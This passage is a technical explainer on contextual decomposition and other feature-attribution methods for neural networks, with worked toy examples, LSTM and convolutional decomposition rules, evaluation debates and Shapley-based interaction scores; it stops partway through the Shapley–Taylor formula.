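# Contextual decomposition and hierarchical interaction attributions for neural networks

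## Background: attributing a prediction to parts of the input

Contextual decomposition (CD) explains a single prediction of a neural network by splitting the output into a part due to a chosen group of inputs, such as a phrase in a sentence or a patch of an image, and a part due to everything else. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced it in *Beyond Word Importance* for networks that classify text. Yu's group at the University of California, Berkeley, later extended it to image classifiers and transformers. CD is one of many attribution methods, which score how much a part of the input, or of the network, contributed to one output.

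Explaining one prediction is a narrower task than explaining a whole network. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define an explanation as the collection of interpretable features that contributed to a decision on a given example. These features are things a person can look at, usually words or pixels. If a network labels a photograph "boat", the explanation might be a heatmap that shows in red the pixels that most supported the label. The network is already trained, and its weights stay fixed. CD and the methods below explain a prediction using the input alone. Other methods trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it, and Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, treat those as a separate branch of the field.

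Such explanations can help reveal when a network is right for a bad reason. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known collection of skin photographs in which about half of the harmless lesions appear next to a colourful sticking plaster, while none of the cancerous ones do. A network trained on these pictures learns to take the plaster as a sign that the lesion is benign. The plaster is a spurious feature, meaning an input that predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter, since a patient with melanoma may wear a plaster too. Testing on more photographs from the same collection would not expose the problem, because the plaster predicts the label there as well, but a heatmap might, if its brightest region were on the plaster.

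### Logits

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. This score is the logit. A function known as softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

If a film review gets a logit of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so logits of 12 and 9 would give the same probability.

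Attribution methods can work on either probabilities or logits, but logits are easier to divide. Near 0 and 1, probabilities change less for the same change in the logits. With two classes, widening the gap between the logits from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the favored class from 50% to 88%, while widening it from 2 to 4 adds only ten points. A logit is also a weighted sum of the network's final internal values (plus, in many networks, a constant), so splitting those values into two parts splits the weighted sum the same way.

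### Five ways to score single features

A toy network makes the standard methods easy to compare. It has two inputs, *not* and *good*, each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Its output is a single logit, above zero for a positive review and below zero for a negative one:

F = 2 × good − 4 × ReLU(not + good − 1)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. "Good" by itself gives a logit of 2, and "not" by itself gives 0. Together they give 2 − 4 = −2, so adding "not" exactly reverses the logit of "good".

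**Gradient times input.** The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ measures how fast the output changes as input i changes slightly. Multiplying it by the input's value gives the score:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

This method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network to score every feature. In a linear model, each score is the feature's coefficient times its value. For ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its sums), Montavon and colleagues show that the scores add up exactly to the output. The toy network has a bias, the −1 inside the ReLU, and its scores for "not good" are −4 for "not" and −2 for "good", which add up to −6 although the output is −2. The method also fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to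 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the score is zero too.

**Integrated gradients.** The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to average the gradient along a straight path from a reference input x′, the baseline, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline represents the absence of signal. The 2017 paper uses an all-black picture for images and zero vectors in place of the words for text. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 gradient computations comes within 5% of the integral. In the toy network, with both words absent as the baseline, "good" raises the logit over the first half of the path and lowers it by the same amount over the second half, so it scores 0, while "not" scores −2. The 2017 paper also argued that the method was the only one to meet certain requirements.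 Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives new sets of axioms under which the method is unique.

**Occlusion.** Here one removes a feature, or replaces it with a neutral value, and records the change:

Rᵢ = F(x) − F(x without feature i)

Removing a feature usually means setting a word's vector to zero in text, or covering a region with a grey or black square in images. Each feature requires one extra forward pass, which adds up for long inputs. The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. In the toy network, occlusion gives −4 to "not" and −2 to "good".

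**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score and pass it backward, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same at each step. A simple sharing rule gives each neuron i a portion of the relevance Rₖ of a neuron k above it, in proportion to what i fed into k:

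Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where a is a neuron's activation and w the weight of its connection to k. Neuron i then adds up its portions from all the neurons it feeds. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass. Bach and colleagues define it by constraints and not by a single algorithm, so different rules qualify, and the choice of rule can change the answer. The rule above gives "not" −2 and "good" 0. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, use a variant that counts the bias among the inputs to a neuron, and that variant gives −4 and −2, with the remaining +4 going to the bias.

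**Shapley value.** This comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Applied to a network, it asks how much the output changes when feature i joins the features already present, and averages that change over all orders in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and F(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. In the toy network, "good" adds 2 if it arrives first and subtracts 2 if it arrives after "not", so it averages 0. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that among explanations consisting of one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three properties, one of which is that the scores add up to the output. Computing Shapley values exactly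 requires the output for all 2ⁿ sets, so practitioners estimate them from samples. Even adding the pixels of a 100-by-100 image one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum of scores | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −4 | −2 | −6 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | −2 | 0 | −2 | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
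| Occlusion | −4 | −2 | −6 | one forward pass per feature |
| LRP (proportional rule) | −2 | 0 | −2 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Shapley value | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2ⁿ outputs, or a sample of them |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this example, but not in general. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values divide it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

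### What a list of scores leaves out

The table does not show that "good" on its own is worth +2, or that "not" reverses its effect. The scores alone also cannot distinguish a network that handles negation from one that does not, because quite different networks can produce the same scores. For example, a network that computes F = −2 × not also outputs −2 for "not good", and integrated gradients, LRP and the Shapley value again give −2 to "not" and 0 to "good", but this network ignores "good". Similarly, gradient times input and occlusion give the same scores as before for F = 4 − 4 × not − 2 × good, where "good" lowers the logit in every context.

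An interaction is the contribution that features make together beyond the sum of their separate contributions. A list with one score per feature cannot show interactions separately, so each method has to include them in the scores of individual words, and methods do this differently.

The same thing happens in trained networks. Murdoch and colleagues looked at a Yelp review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite", which is negative overall. In a simple linear model, "favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile. Yet gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and an earlier decomposition method all scored it as neutral or highly negative. Such scores can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the network computed its output. In the toy network, deleting "good" from "not good" does raise the logit from −2 to 0, which is the change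 occlusion measures.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between input features. Recent papers still raise this limitation. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses a model of insurance costs, for which a conventional attribution shows smoking raising the predicted charge by a large amount. The attribution does not separate the effect of smoking alone from its effect in combination with the person's other characteristics. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) likewise argues that additive summaries hide how features depend on one another.

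### The network parts that matter later

In the architectures that CD covers, interactions arise mostly where the network multiplies two quantities or applies a nonlinear function.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sentence one word at a time. It carries along a cell state c, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state h. At word t it computes three gates, the input gate i, the forget gate f and the output gate o, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate update g. All four depend on the current word and on the previous hidden state. The network then updates its memory:

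cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. After the last word, a final layer turns h into logits. When the network reaches "good" after "not", the previous hidden state already carries information about "not". Both iₜ and gₜ therefore contain contributions from both words, and multiplying them mixes those contributions. Murdoch and colleagues built CD on this observation.

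A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers when CD appeared, slides a small grid of weights across the picture. At each position it computes a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid and adds a bias. The weighted sum is easy to divide between two groups of pixels, although the bias belongs to neither. The ReLU that usually follows is harder to divide. If one group contributes 3 and the other −2, the ReLU outputs 1. Applying it to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3 rather than 1, so any method that splits the output needs a rule for handling the difference.

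Transformers move information between words with attention heads. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, set out the computation for one head. The current position produces a query vector q, and each position i that it can draw on produces a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

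αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

y = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. In models that generate text, such as GPT, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, while in models that read a complete sentence, such as BERT, it can draw on all of them. Attention involves two multiplications, query by key and weight by value, with a softmax between them.

### The line of work

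Murdoch began the original work on CD during an internship at Google Brain, where Liu worked; Yu was at Berkeley. Their 2018 paper covered only LSTMs. In June 2018, *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, by Singh, Murdoch and Yu, extended CD to convolutional and other networks. It also added agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which arranges feature groups into a tree. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2019. Laura Rieger of the Technical University of Denmark then joined Singh, Murdoch and Yu on contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which uses CD scores during training to steer a network away from spurious features. They released it as a preprint in 2019 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with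 reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) reviews all three methods. Aliyah Hsu, Yu and five colleagues released a version for transformers as a preprint in July 2024 and published it at ICLR 2025. It applies CD to a transformer's internal components as well as to its input words, to find circuits, the subsets of components that carry out a given task.

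## Splitting an output into the part due to a feature group

CD runs the network forward on the full input and keeps two running totals for every internal value. The relevant part, β, is the share that comes from the chosen phrase, and the irrelevant part, γ, is the remainder. In an LSTM, this applies to both the hidden state and the cell state at each word t:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

All four parts are zero before the first word. After the last word, T, the final layer multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix W, so the logits are Wβ_T + Wγ_T, and Wβ_T is the phrase's score. Murdoch and colleagues read this score like a coefficient in logistic regression, the standard linear model for predicting a category. A score of 1 for "positive" means that the phrase adds 1 to that logit. The two totals are difficult to carry through operations that mix them, which in an LSTM are the nonlinear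 functions inside the gates and the multiplications between gates and memory.

### Dividing a gate

Each gate applies a nonlinear function to a sum. The input gate, for example, is

iₜ = σ(Wᵢxₜ + Vᵢhₜ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where xₜ is the vector for the current word, Wᵢ and Vᵢ are weight matrices, bᵢ is a bias, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The forget and output gates have the same form with their own weights, and the candidate update g uses tanh instead of σ. Writing hₜ₋₁ as βₜ₋₁ + γₜ₋₁ leaves four terms inside the function: the current word, the earlier words of the phrase, the earlier words outside it, and the bias. The sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the sigmoids, so CD needs some way to give each term its own contribution L, such that

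tanh(y₁ + … + y_N) = L(y₁) + … + L(y_N)

An earlier method by Murdoch and Arthur Szlam, cell decomposition (2017), added the terms one at a time and credited each with the change it made. That works when the terms have a natural order. The terms inside a gate have none, so CD averages over every possible order. With two terms, the contribution of the first is

L(y₁) = ½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

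If y₁ is 2 and y₂ is −1, y₁ adds 0.96 when it comes first and 1.52 when it comes second, so L(y₁) is the average, 1.24. Similarly, L(y₂) is −0.48, and the two sum to tanh(1), or 0.76. These are Shapley values again, but the players are the terms of one small sum instead of the words of the input. The sum never has more than four terms, so CD can compute the average over all orders exactly.

Murdoch and colleagues considered only the orders in which the bias comes first, because this gave better results. The sigmoid equals ½ at zero, and with this convention the bias's contribution can include that half, so that the contributions add up to the gate's value.

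### Dividing the products

With every gate written as a sum, CD can multiply out the memory update, cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ. Let iᵝ be the phrase's share of the input gate, iᵞ the share of all other words and iᵇ the share of the bias, and likewise for f and g. The current word counts toward the phrase's share only if it belongs to the phrase. The relevant part of the new cell state is then βᶜₜ = βᶠₜ + βᵘₜ, with

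βᶠₜ = (fᵝ + fᵇ) ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁

βᵘₜ = iᵝ ⊙ gᵝ + iᵝ ⊙ gᵇ + iᵇ ⊙ gᵝ

A product counts as relevant if both factors come from the phrase, or if one comes from the phrase and the other from a bias. Everything else goes to γ, namely any product with a factor from a word outside the phrase, and the product of two biases.

The last step turns the cell state into the hidden state. Here CD divides only the tanh and leaves the output gate whole:

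βₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(βᶜₜ)

γₜ = oₜ ⊙ L(γᶜₜ)

Murdoch and colleagues also tried dividing the output gate and saw no improvement. Every word so far influences the undivided gate, so a phrase's score still depends on its context.

A single memory cell reading "not good" shows the whole calculation. Take "good" as the chosen phrase. Suppose that at this word the input gate is 0.5, with 0.2 coming from "good", −0.3 from "not" and 0.6 from the bias. Suppose also that the candidate update is −0.1, with 0.8, −1.0 and 0.1 coming from the same three sources. Multiplying the two gives nine products:

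| | Update: "good" (0.8) | Update: "not" (−1.0) | Update: bias (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: "good" (0.2) | 0.16, to β | −0.20, to γ | 0.02, to β |
| Gate: "not" (−0.3) | −0.24, to γ | 0.30, to γ | −0.03, to γ |
| Gate: bias (0.6) | 0.48, to β | −0.60, to γ | 0.06, to γ |

The relevant products add up to 0.66 and the others to −0.71, so the update is −0.05. If the memory already holds −0.45 from "not" after the forget gate, the new cell state is −0.50, with a relevant part of 0.66 and an irrelevant part of −1.16. Splitting the tanh between the two parts gives 0.47 and −0.93, and an output gate of 0.8 reduces these to 0.375 and −0.745. If the final weight for "positive" is 2, the logit is −0.74, of which "good" contributes +0.75 and the rest −1.49. The prediction is negative, but "good" still has a positive score. None of the five standard methods gave "good" a positive score for the same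 phrase in the toy network described earlier.

### Rules for convolutional networks

The same method works for any layered network, provided each type of layer has a rule that maps a pair (β, γ) to a new pair that sums to the layer's output. Hsu and colleagues describe the general principle as writing a layer's output in terms of β and γ, then collecting the terms that depend only on β. Applying the rules layer by layer decomposes the logits and takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

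In 2018, two groups independently worked out rules for convolutional networks. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, studied networks that read a word letter by letter and predict its grammatical features. They kept the averaging over orders, applied it to the ReLU, and counted the bias as part of γ. Singh and colleagues started with similar rules but found that these did not perform well on deeper networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so they changed how the rules treat biases and the ReLU.

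**Biases.** A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds a bias b. The multiplication applies to β and γ separately. Singh and colleagues then divide the bias in proportion to the absolute size of the two results:

βᵢ = Wβᵢ₋₁ + b × |Wβᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

γᵢ = Wγᵢ₋₁ + b × |Wγᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|)

Here i numbers the layers. If Wβ is 3, Wγ is −1 and b is 2, the relevant part receives three quarters of the bias and the irrelevant part one quarter. The two parts are then 4.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct value, 4. Counting the whole bias as irrelevant would give 3 and 1, with the same sum. Everything outside the chosen patch would then appear to support the unit, whereas it appears to oppose the unit when the bias is split proportionally.

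Hsu and colleagues kept this rule for transformers and say it is meant to prevent the bias from affecting the relative magnitudes of β and γ. It does this when Wβ and Wγ have the same sign, so 3 and 1 become 4.5 and 1.5. When the signs differ, as in the example, a ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 9 to 1. The rule still ensures that a patch that contributes nothing to a unit receives none of the unit's bias, so distant patches are not credited for constants.

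Many image networks use max-pooling, which shrinks their internal maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighborhood. CD passes on β and γ from the position where their total, β + γ, is largest. Suppose one position has β = 5 and γ = −4, and its neighbor has β = 1 and γ = 2. The totals are 1 and 3, so the layer outputs 3 and CD passes on β = 1 and γ = 2. Taking the maximum of each part separately would give β = 5 and γ = 2, which add up to 7 instead of 3.

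**ReLU.** With only two terms, the averaging rule is

βᵢ = ½ [ReLU(βᵢ₋₁) + ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(γᵢ₋₁)]

and γᵢ is whatever remains of the output. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a simpler rule, which applies the ReLU to the relevant part as if nothing else had arrived:

βᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

γᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(βᵢ₋₁)

### An exact sum does not fix the split

CD's two parts always add up to the network's output, and Murdoch and colleagues call the decomposition exact. This guarantees less than it may seem to. Any number at all could serve as β, as long as γ makes up the difference. The two ReLU rules show how much room that leaves:

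| Input to the ReLU | True output | Averaging rule (β, γ) | Later rule (β, γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, γ = −3 | 0 | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| β = −2, γ = 5 | 3 | −1, 4 | 0, 3 |

In the first row the unit is off, and both rules return parts that sum to zero, but one gives the chosen group twice as much as the other. In the second row the chosen group lowers the unit's input. The averaging rule gives the group a negative contribution, while the later rule gives it zero, because its β can never be negative directly after a ReLU. Godin and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2018, writing that the total is exact but the division into relevant and irrelevant parts is an approximation.

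The later rule also treats the two sides unequally, because in effect it always counts the chosen group first. In the first row, the group that contributes 2 scores 2 when chosen, and the group that contributes −3 scores 0 when chosen. These scores add up to 2, although the unit outputs 0. Under the averaging rule, the scores are 1 and −1 whichever group is chosen. So when someone uses the later rule to score two halves of an image separately, the two scores may not add up to the logit.

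Singh and colleagues justified the changes by their results, comparing heatmaps for VGG-16, a standard photograph classifier, under the old rules, each change alone, and both together. Dividing the bias reduced the noise in the maps. The new ReLU rule stopped scores from growing unrealistically large in areas that, in their judgment, should not have influenced the decision. The changes made little difference on their smaller networks, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. Choosing rules this way is reasonable when no derivation favors either, but it relies on the researchers' judgment of which areas a heatmap should highlight.

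The later rules are similar to setting everything in the photograph outside the chosen patch to zero and running the network on the result. Each ReLU would then receive the patch's contribution plus the full bias. CD calculates β in almost the same way, but it includes only a share of each bias, and its max-pooling steps use the positions that had the largest values for the complete photograph. Singh and colleagues compared the two methods on VGG-16 and found the results similar in the early layers and visibly different in the later ones.

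### Tests on words and phrases

Murdoch and colleagues tested the original LSTM version on two collections of reviews, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and Yelp. SST consists of film reviews of 2 to 52 words, with labels for individual phrases as well as whole reviews. The Yelp reviews average 160 words, so to save computing time they explained only a sample of reviews of at most 40 words. Their LSTM classified 87.2% of SST reviews correctly and misclassified 4.6% of Yelp reviews. The SST version had 168 hidden units, which is tiny by today's standards.

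They began with single words. A logistic regression gives each word one fixed weight, and people generally accept these weights as an explanation of what the model does. If a method scores an LSTM's words sensibly, they argued, its scores should be related to those weights. The first two columns of numbers below give the correlations.

| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposed phrases, SST |
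|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

CD was slightly ahead of integrated gradients on SST and came second to cell decomposition on Yelp. Integrated gradients was also awkward to run. Murdoch and colleagues had to ask the method's creators about settings, used a row of full stops as the baseline, and excluded about 6% of the Yelp sample because of numerical problems.

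Arras and colleagues object that such a linear model is the wrong standard. It treats a review as a bag of words, ignoring the order and context that an LSTM can use. The LSTM may well treat "good" differently after "not", and a method that captures this accurately will agree less with the linear model's fixed weights. On SST the LSTM was four points more accurate than the linear model, so the two did not make all their decisions the same way. A difference as small as 0.758 against 0.724 is therefore weak evidence about which method describes the LSTM better. A correlation as low as 0.375 is harder to explain this way, since most words in most reviews presumably have roughly their usual meaning.

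CD should have an advantage on phrases. In "used to be my favorite", which the other methods handled badly, CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp reviews for similar phrases of up to five words that have a strong sentiment but contain a shorter phrase with the opposite sentiment. The scores of the positive and negative inner phrases had nearly identical distributions under the other methods but clearly separate distributions under CD.

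They repeated the search on SST for longer passages, one third to two thirds of a review, whose label was the opposite of the review's. One such review starts by praising an actress and ends by complaining about her choices. They measured how well each method separated positive from negative passages with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of positive passages scoring above it and the share of negative ones. A value of 1 means perfect separation. CD reached 0.74, and the next best method, gradient times input, reached 0.61. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive passages a negative score. Cell decomposition, the best method for single words on Yelp, got 0 because it tended to score the negative passages higher.

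Arras and colleagues extend their objection to these tests, because a human label for a phrase also ignores the rest of the sentence. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use the "favorite" example to argue more broadly that a network need not reach its answer the way a person would. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, and it got 65.7% right. When they deleted the questions, the model still gave the same answer in 64% of cases. A faithful explanation of that model would give the question little weight, and a human judge would mark it as wrong.

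This criticism weakens the case against the other methods more than the case for CD. Ju and colleagues concede that an attribution method has no access to the human labels, so when its scores match them, the match probably comes from something in the network. A mismatch is weaker evidence against a method, because the network itself may be doing something odd. The 2018 results are a fair reason to think that the LSTM represented "favorite" as positive and that CD detected this, but they do not show that integrated gradients or occlusion gave wrong results for what those methods measure.

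There is also no obvious neutral test to replace human labels. A common test removes the words that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Ju and colleagues point out that removing words is itself a form of occlusion, so the test favors methods that resemble it. They could make any of three methods come out best by changing whether they deleted the words, replaced them with likely alternatives, or substituted a blank token.

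Godin and colleagues avoided this problem by adding an artificial clue, so that the right answer did not depend on anyone's reading of a sentence. They trained a convolutional network to tell singular Spanish words from plural ones, and added an artificial character to the front of some words. In one version, the character appeared on every singular word and no plural word. The network reached 100% accuracy on the singular words, and CD ranked the artificial character highest every time. In another version, the character was equally common on both kinds of word, and CD assigned it little importance. As they reduced the clue's reliability step by step, the real ending of the word gained importance. But the network was shallow and the clue was a single character, so the experiment does not test whether CD divides phrases correctly or works in deep networks.

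### Generalised CD and what a language model assumes by default

The original 2018 rules leave out some products that one might want to count as relevant. In "The boys near the car greet", the verb must be plural because of "boys". The LSTM has to retain that information while it reads "near the car", and those words help set the gates that keep or discard it. The rules assign the product of a later word's gate and the memory of "boys" to γ, so the score for "boys" omits part of its influence.

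In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) present Generalised CD, which groups the products by type and lets the researcher choose which types count as relevant. For a phrase's own contribution, they add two types to the original list. The first combines content from the phrase with a gate from other words, fᵞ ⊙ βᶜₜ₋₁ and iᵞ ⊙ gᵝ. The reverse case, with the phrase as gate and other words as content, stays in γ. The second is the product of two biases, iᵇ ⊙ gᵇ, but only at words inside the phrase. In the "not good" table, if the shares stay the same, these additions move −0.24 and 0.06 to the relevant side and lower the contribution of "good" to the update from 0.66 to 0.48.

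They also disagreed with putting the bias first in every order, and averaged over all orders instead. A term that always comes first gets the same contribution however large the other terms are, and in practice this gave the biases too large a contribution.

Researchers can study different questions about the same network by changing what they include in β, the relevant part. Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They first measured how often it preferred the verb form that agreed with the subject in sentences like "The boys near the car greet". They then repeated the test using only β, under three selections. The first kept the subject's contribution, the second kept the contribution of the network's biases and initial state, and the third kept the subject's contribution but excluded any product involving a bias.

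| Subject and nearby noun | Full network | Subject | Biases | Subject without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The network handles singular and plural verbs differently. A plural subject is enough to produce a plural verb, and removing the distracting noun makes the network more accurate. The network barely needs the subject to produce a singular verb, because the biases alone are almost always enough. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the network treats singular as the default and switches to plural only when it finds evidence. Word frequency does not explain this default, since the plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as common in the training text as the singular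 ones.

The table also shows how much the choice of rule matters in practice. Jumelet and colleagues first ran the experiment with the bias fixed in first place, and noticed the effect of this choice only after reviewers had read the paper. Under the old rule, the last column for singular subjects was 14.8% and 14.3%, compared with 72.7% and 60.5% under the new one. The asymmetry between singular and plural appears under both rules, so the conclusion holds, but the size of the effect depends heavily on a convention that the exact sum does not determine.

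Pronouns showed a similar pattern. The researchers used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", where either "he" or "she" could follow. When both people were unambiguously female, the network preferred "she" in nearly 99% of cases, and CD traced this to the female nouns. When both nouns were instead stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse and housekeeper, the network preferred "he" in 85% of sentences. The contribution of the network's bias terms favored "he" in every sentence of every type. In this case the default was also the more frequent form, with "he" almost four times as common as "she" in the training text.

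These results come from LSTMs of the late 2010s, but other methods have since found similar defaults in transformers. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) had three 7-billion-parameter language models translate English sentences into Italian, where most job titles have a gender. When the English didn't indicate the person's gender, Llama 2 used the masculine form in 85.3% of cases, and a version with further training on translation data did so in 85.6%. Training that version to follow instructions lowered the figure to 75.2%. These percentages describe the models' translations, so they are evidence of a masculine default but don't show where in the network it is.

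*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from inside the network by tracing which features determine whether a verb is singular or plural. The most important mechanism in every dataset was a feature that selects singular verbs by default, and plural nouns worked mainly by suppressing it. Other features directly promoted plural verbs but mattered less.

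## What counts as an interaction between features

CD scores whole phrases as well as single words, so it can also measure interactions, the contributions that words make together beyond the sum of their separate ones. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these logits for "positive":

| Words present | Logit |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

If each word only added its own effect, "not good" would get −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. It actually gets −1.5, so the interaction is −3.

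As in the earlier toy network, Shapley values don't show this number. "Not" lowers the logit by 0.5 if it is added first and by 3.5 if it is added after "good", so its Shapley value is the average, −2. "Good" raises the logit by 2 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added after "not", so its Shapley value is 0.5.

### The CD interaction score and the negation test

The CD interaction score is the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of its parts:

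I(not, good) = CD(not good) − CD(not) − CD(good)

All three scores come from the same complete sentence, with a different phrase chosen as relevant each time. In the memory cell from the previous section, two of the nine products, −0.20 and −0.24, had one factor from "not" and one from "good". CD counts them as relevant when the phrase is "not good" and as irrelevant when the phrase is either word alone. If the shares inside the gates stay the same, the subtraction leaves only these two products, so the interaction in the memory update is −0.44. Later steps of the network change its size before it reaches the logit.

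Murdoch and colleagues used this score to test whether their LSTM had learned negation. SST divides every phrase into two smaller ones, so they could search for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation, such as "not", "never" or "lacks", followed by something positive or negative. Some negations turn a negative phrase positive ("isn't a bad film") and others do the reverse ("isn't very interesting"). For each one, they subtracted the CD scores of the negation word and the negated phrase from the score of the whole phrase.

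The two kinds of negation received clearly different scores. These scores also lay toward opposite ends of the distribution for all interactions in short phrases, so negation was among the strongest interactions the LSTM had learned. Occlusion, which Murdoch and colleagues call leave-one-out, was the only other method they tested that could produce interaction scores. It detected some of the negations, but its scores for the two kinds overlapped around zero. The evidence is a plot of the distributions, with no measure of how far apart they are.

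CD also produces a vector for each interaction, because it splits the LSTM's final hidden state and not only the logit. When Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over the dataset, the nearest neighbors of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". This suggests that the LSTM handles different negations similarly, although these are selected examples.

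### Interaction scores based on Shapley values

Other methods define interactions from the network's outputs alone. Most start from the calculation that gave −3 for "not good", which for any two features i and j is

δᵢⱼF(T) = F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T)

Here T is the set of other features present, and F(T) is the output when only the features in T are present. With two features, T can only be empty, so all three methods below give −3. With more features, the interaction can change with T, and the methods average over the possible sets T differently.

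Adding "very" to the example changes the interaction between "not" and "good". Suppose "very" alone gives 0, "not very" gives −0.5, "very good" gives 3 and "not very good" gives −1.7. The interaction is then −4.2, compared with −3 without "very".

**Shapley interaction index.** Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived this index for cooperative games. For a pair, it is

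Σ |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × δᵢⱼF(T)

where the sum runs over all sets T without i and j. This gives every size of T the same total weight, so "not" and "good" get the average of −3 and −4.2, which is −3.6. Single features keep their ordinary Shapley values. Those already add up to the output, so the total overshoots once the pair scores are included.

**Shapley–Taylor index.** Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, wanted the single and pair scores together to add up to the output. They score a single feature by its effect when nothing else is present, F({i}) − F(∅). A pair gets

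(2/n) Σ δᵢⱼF(T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

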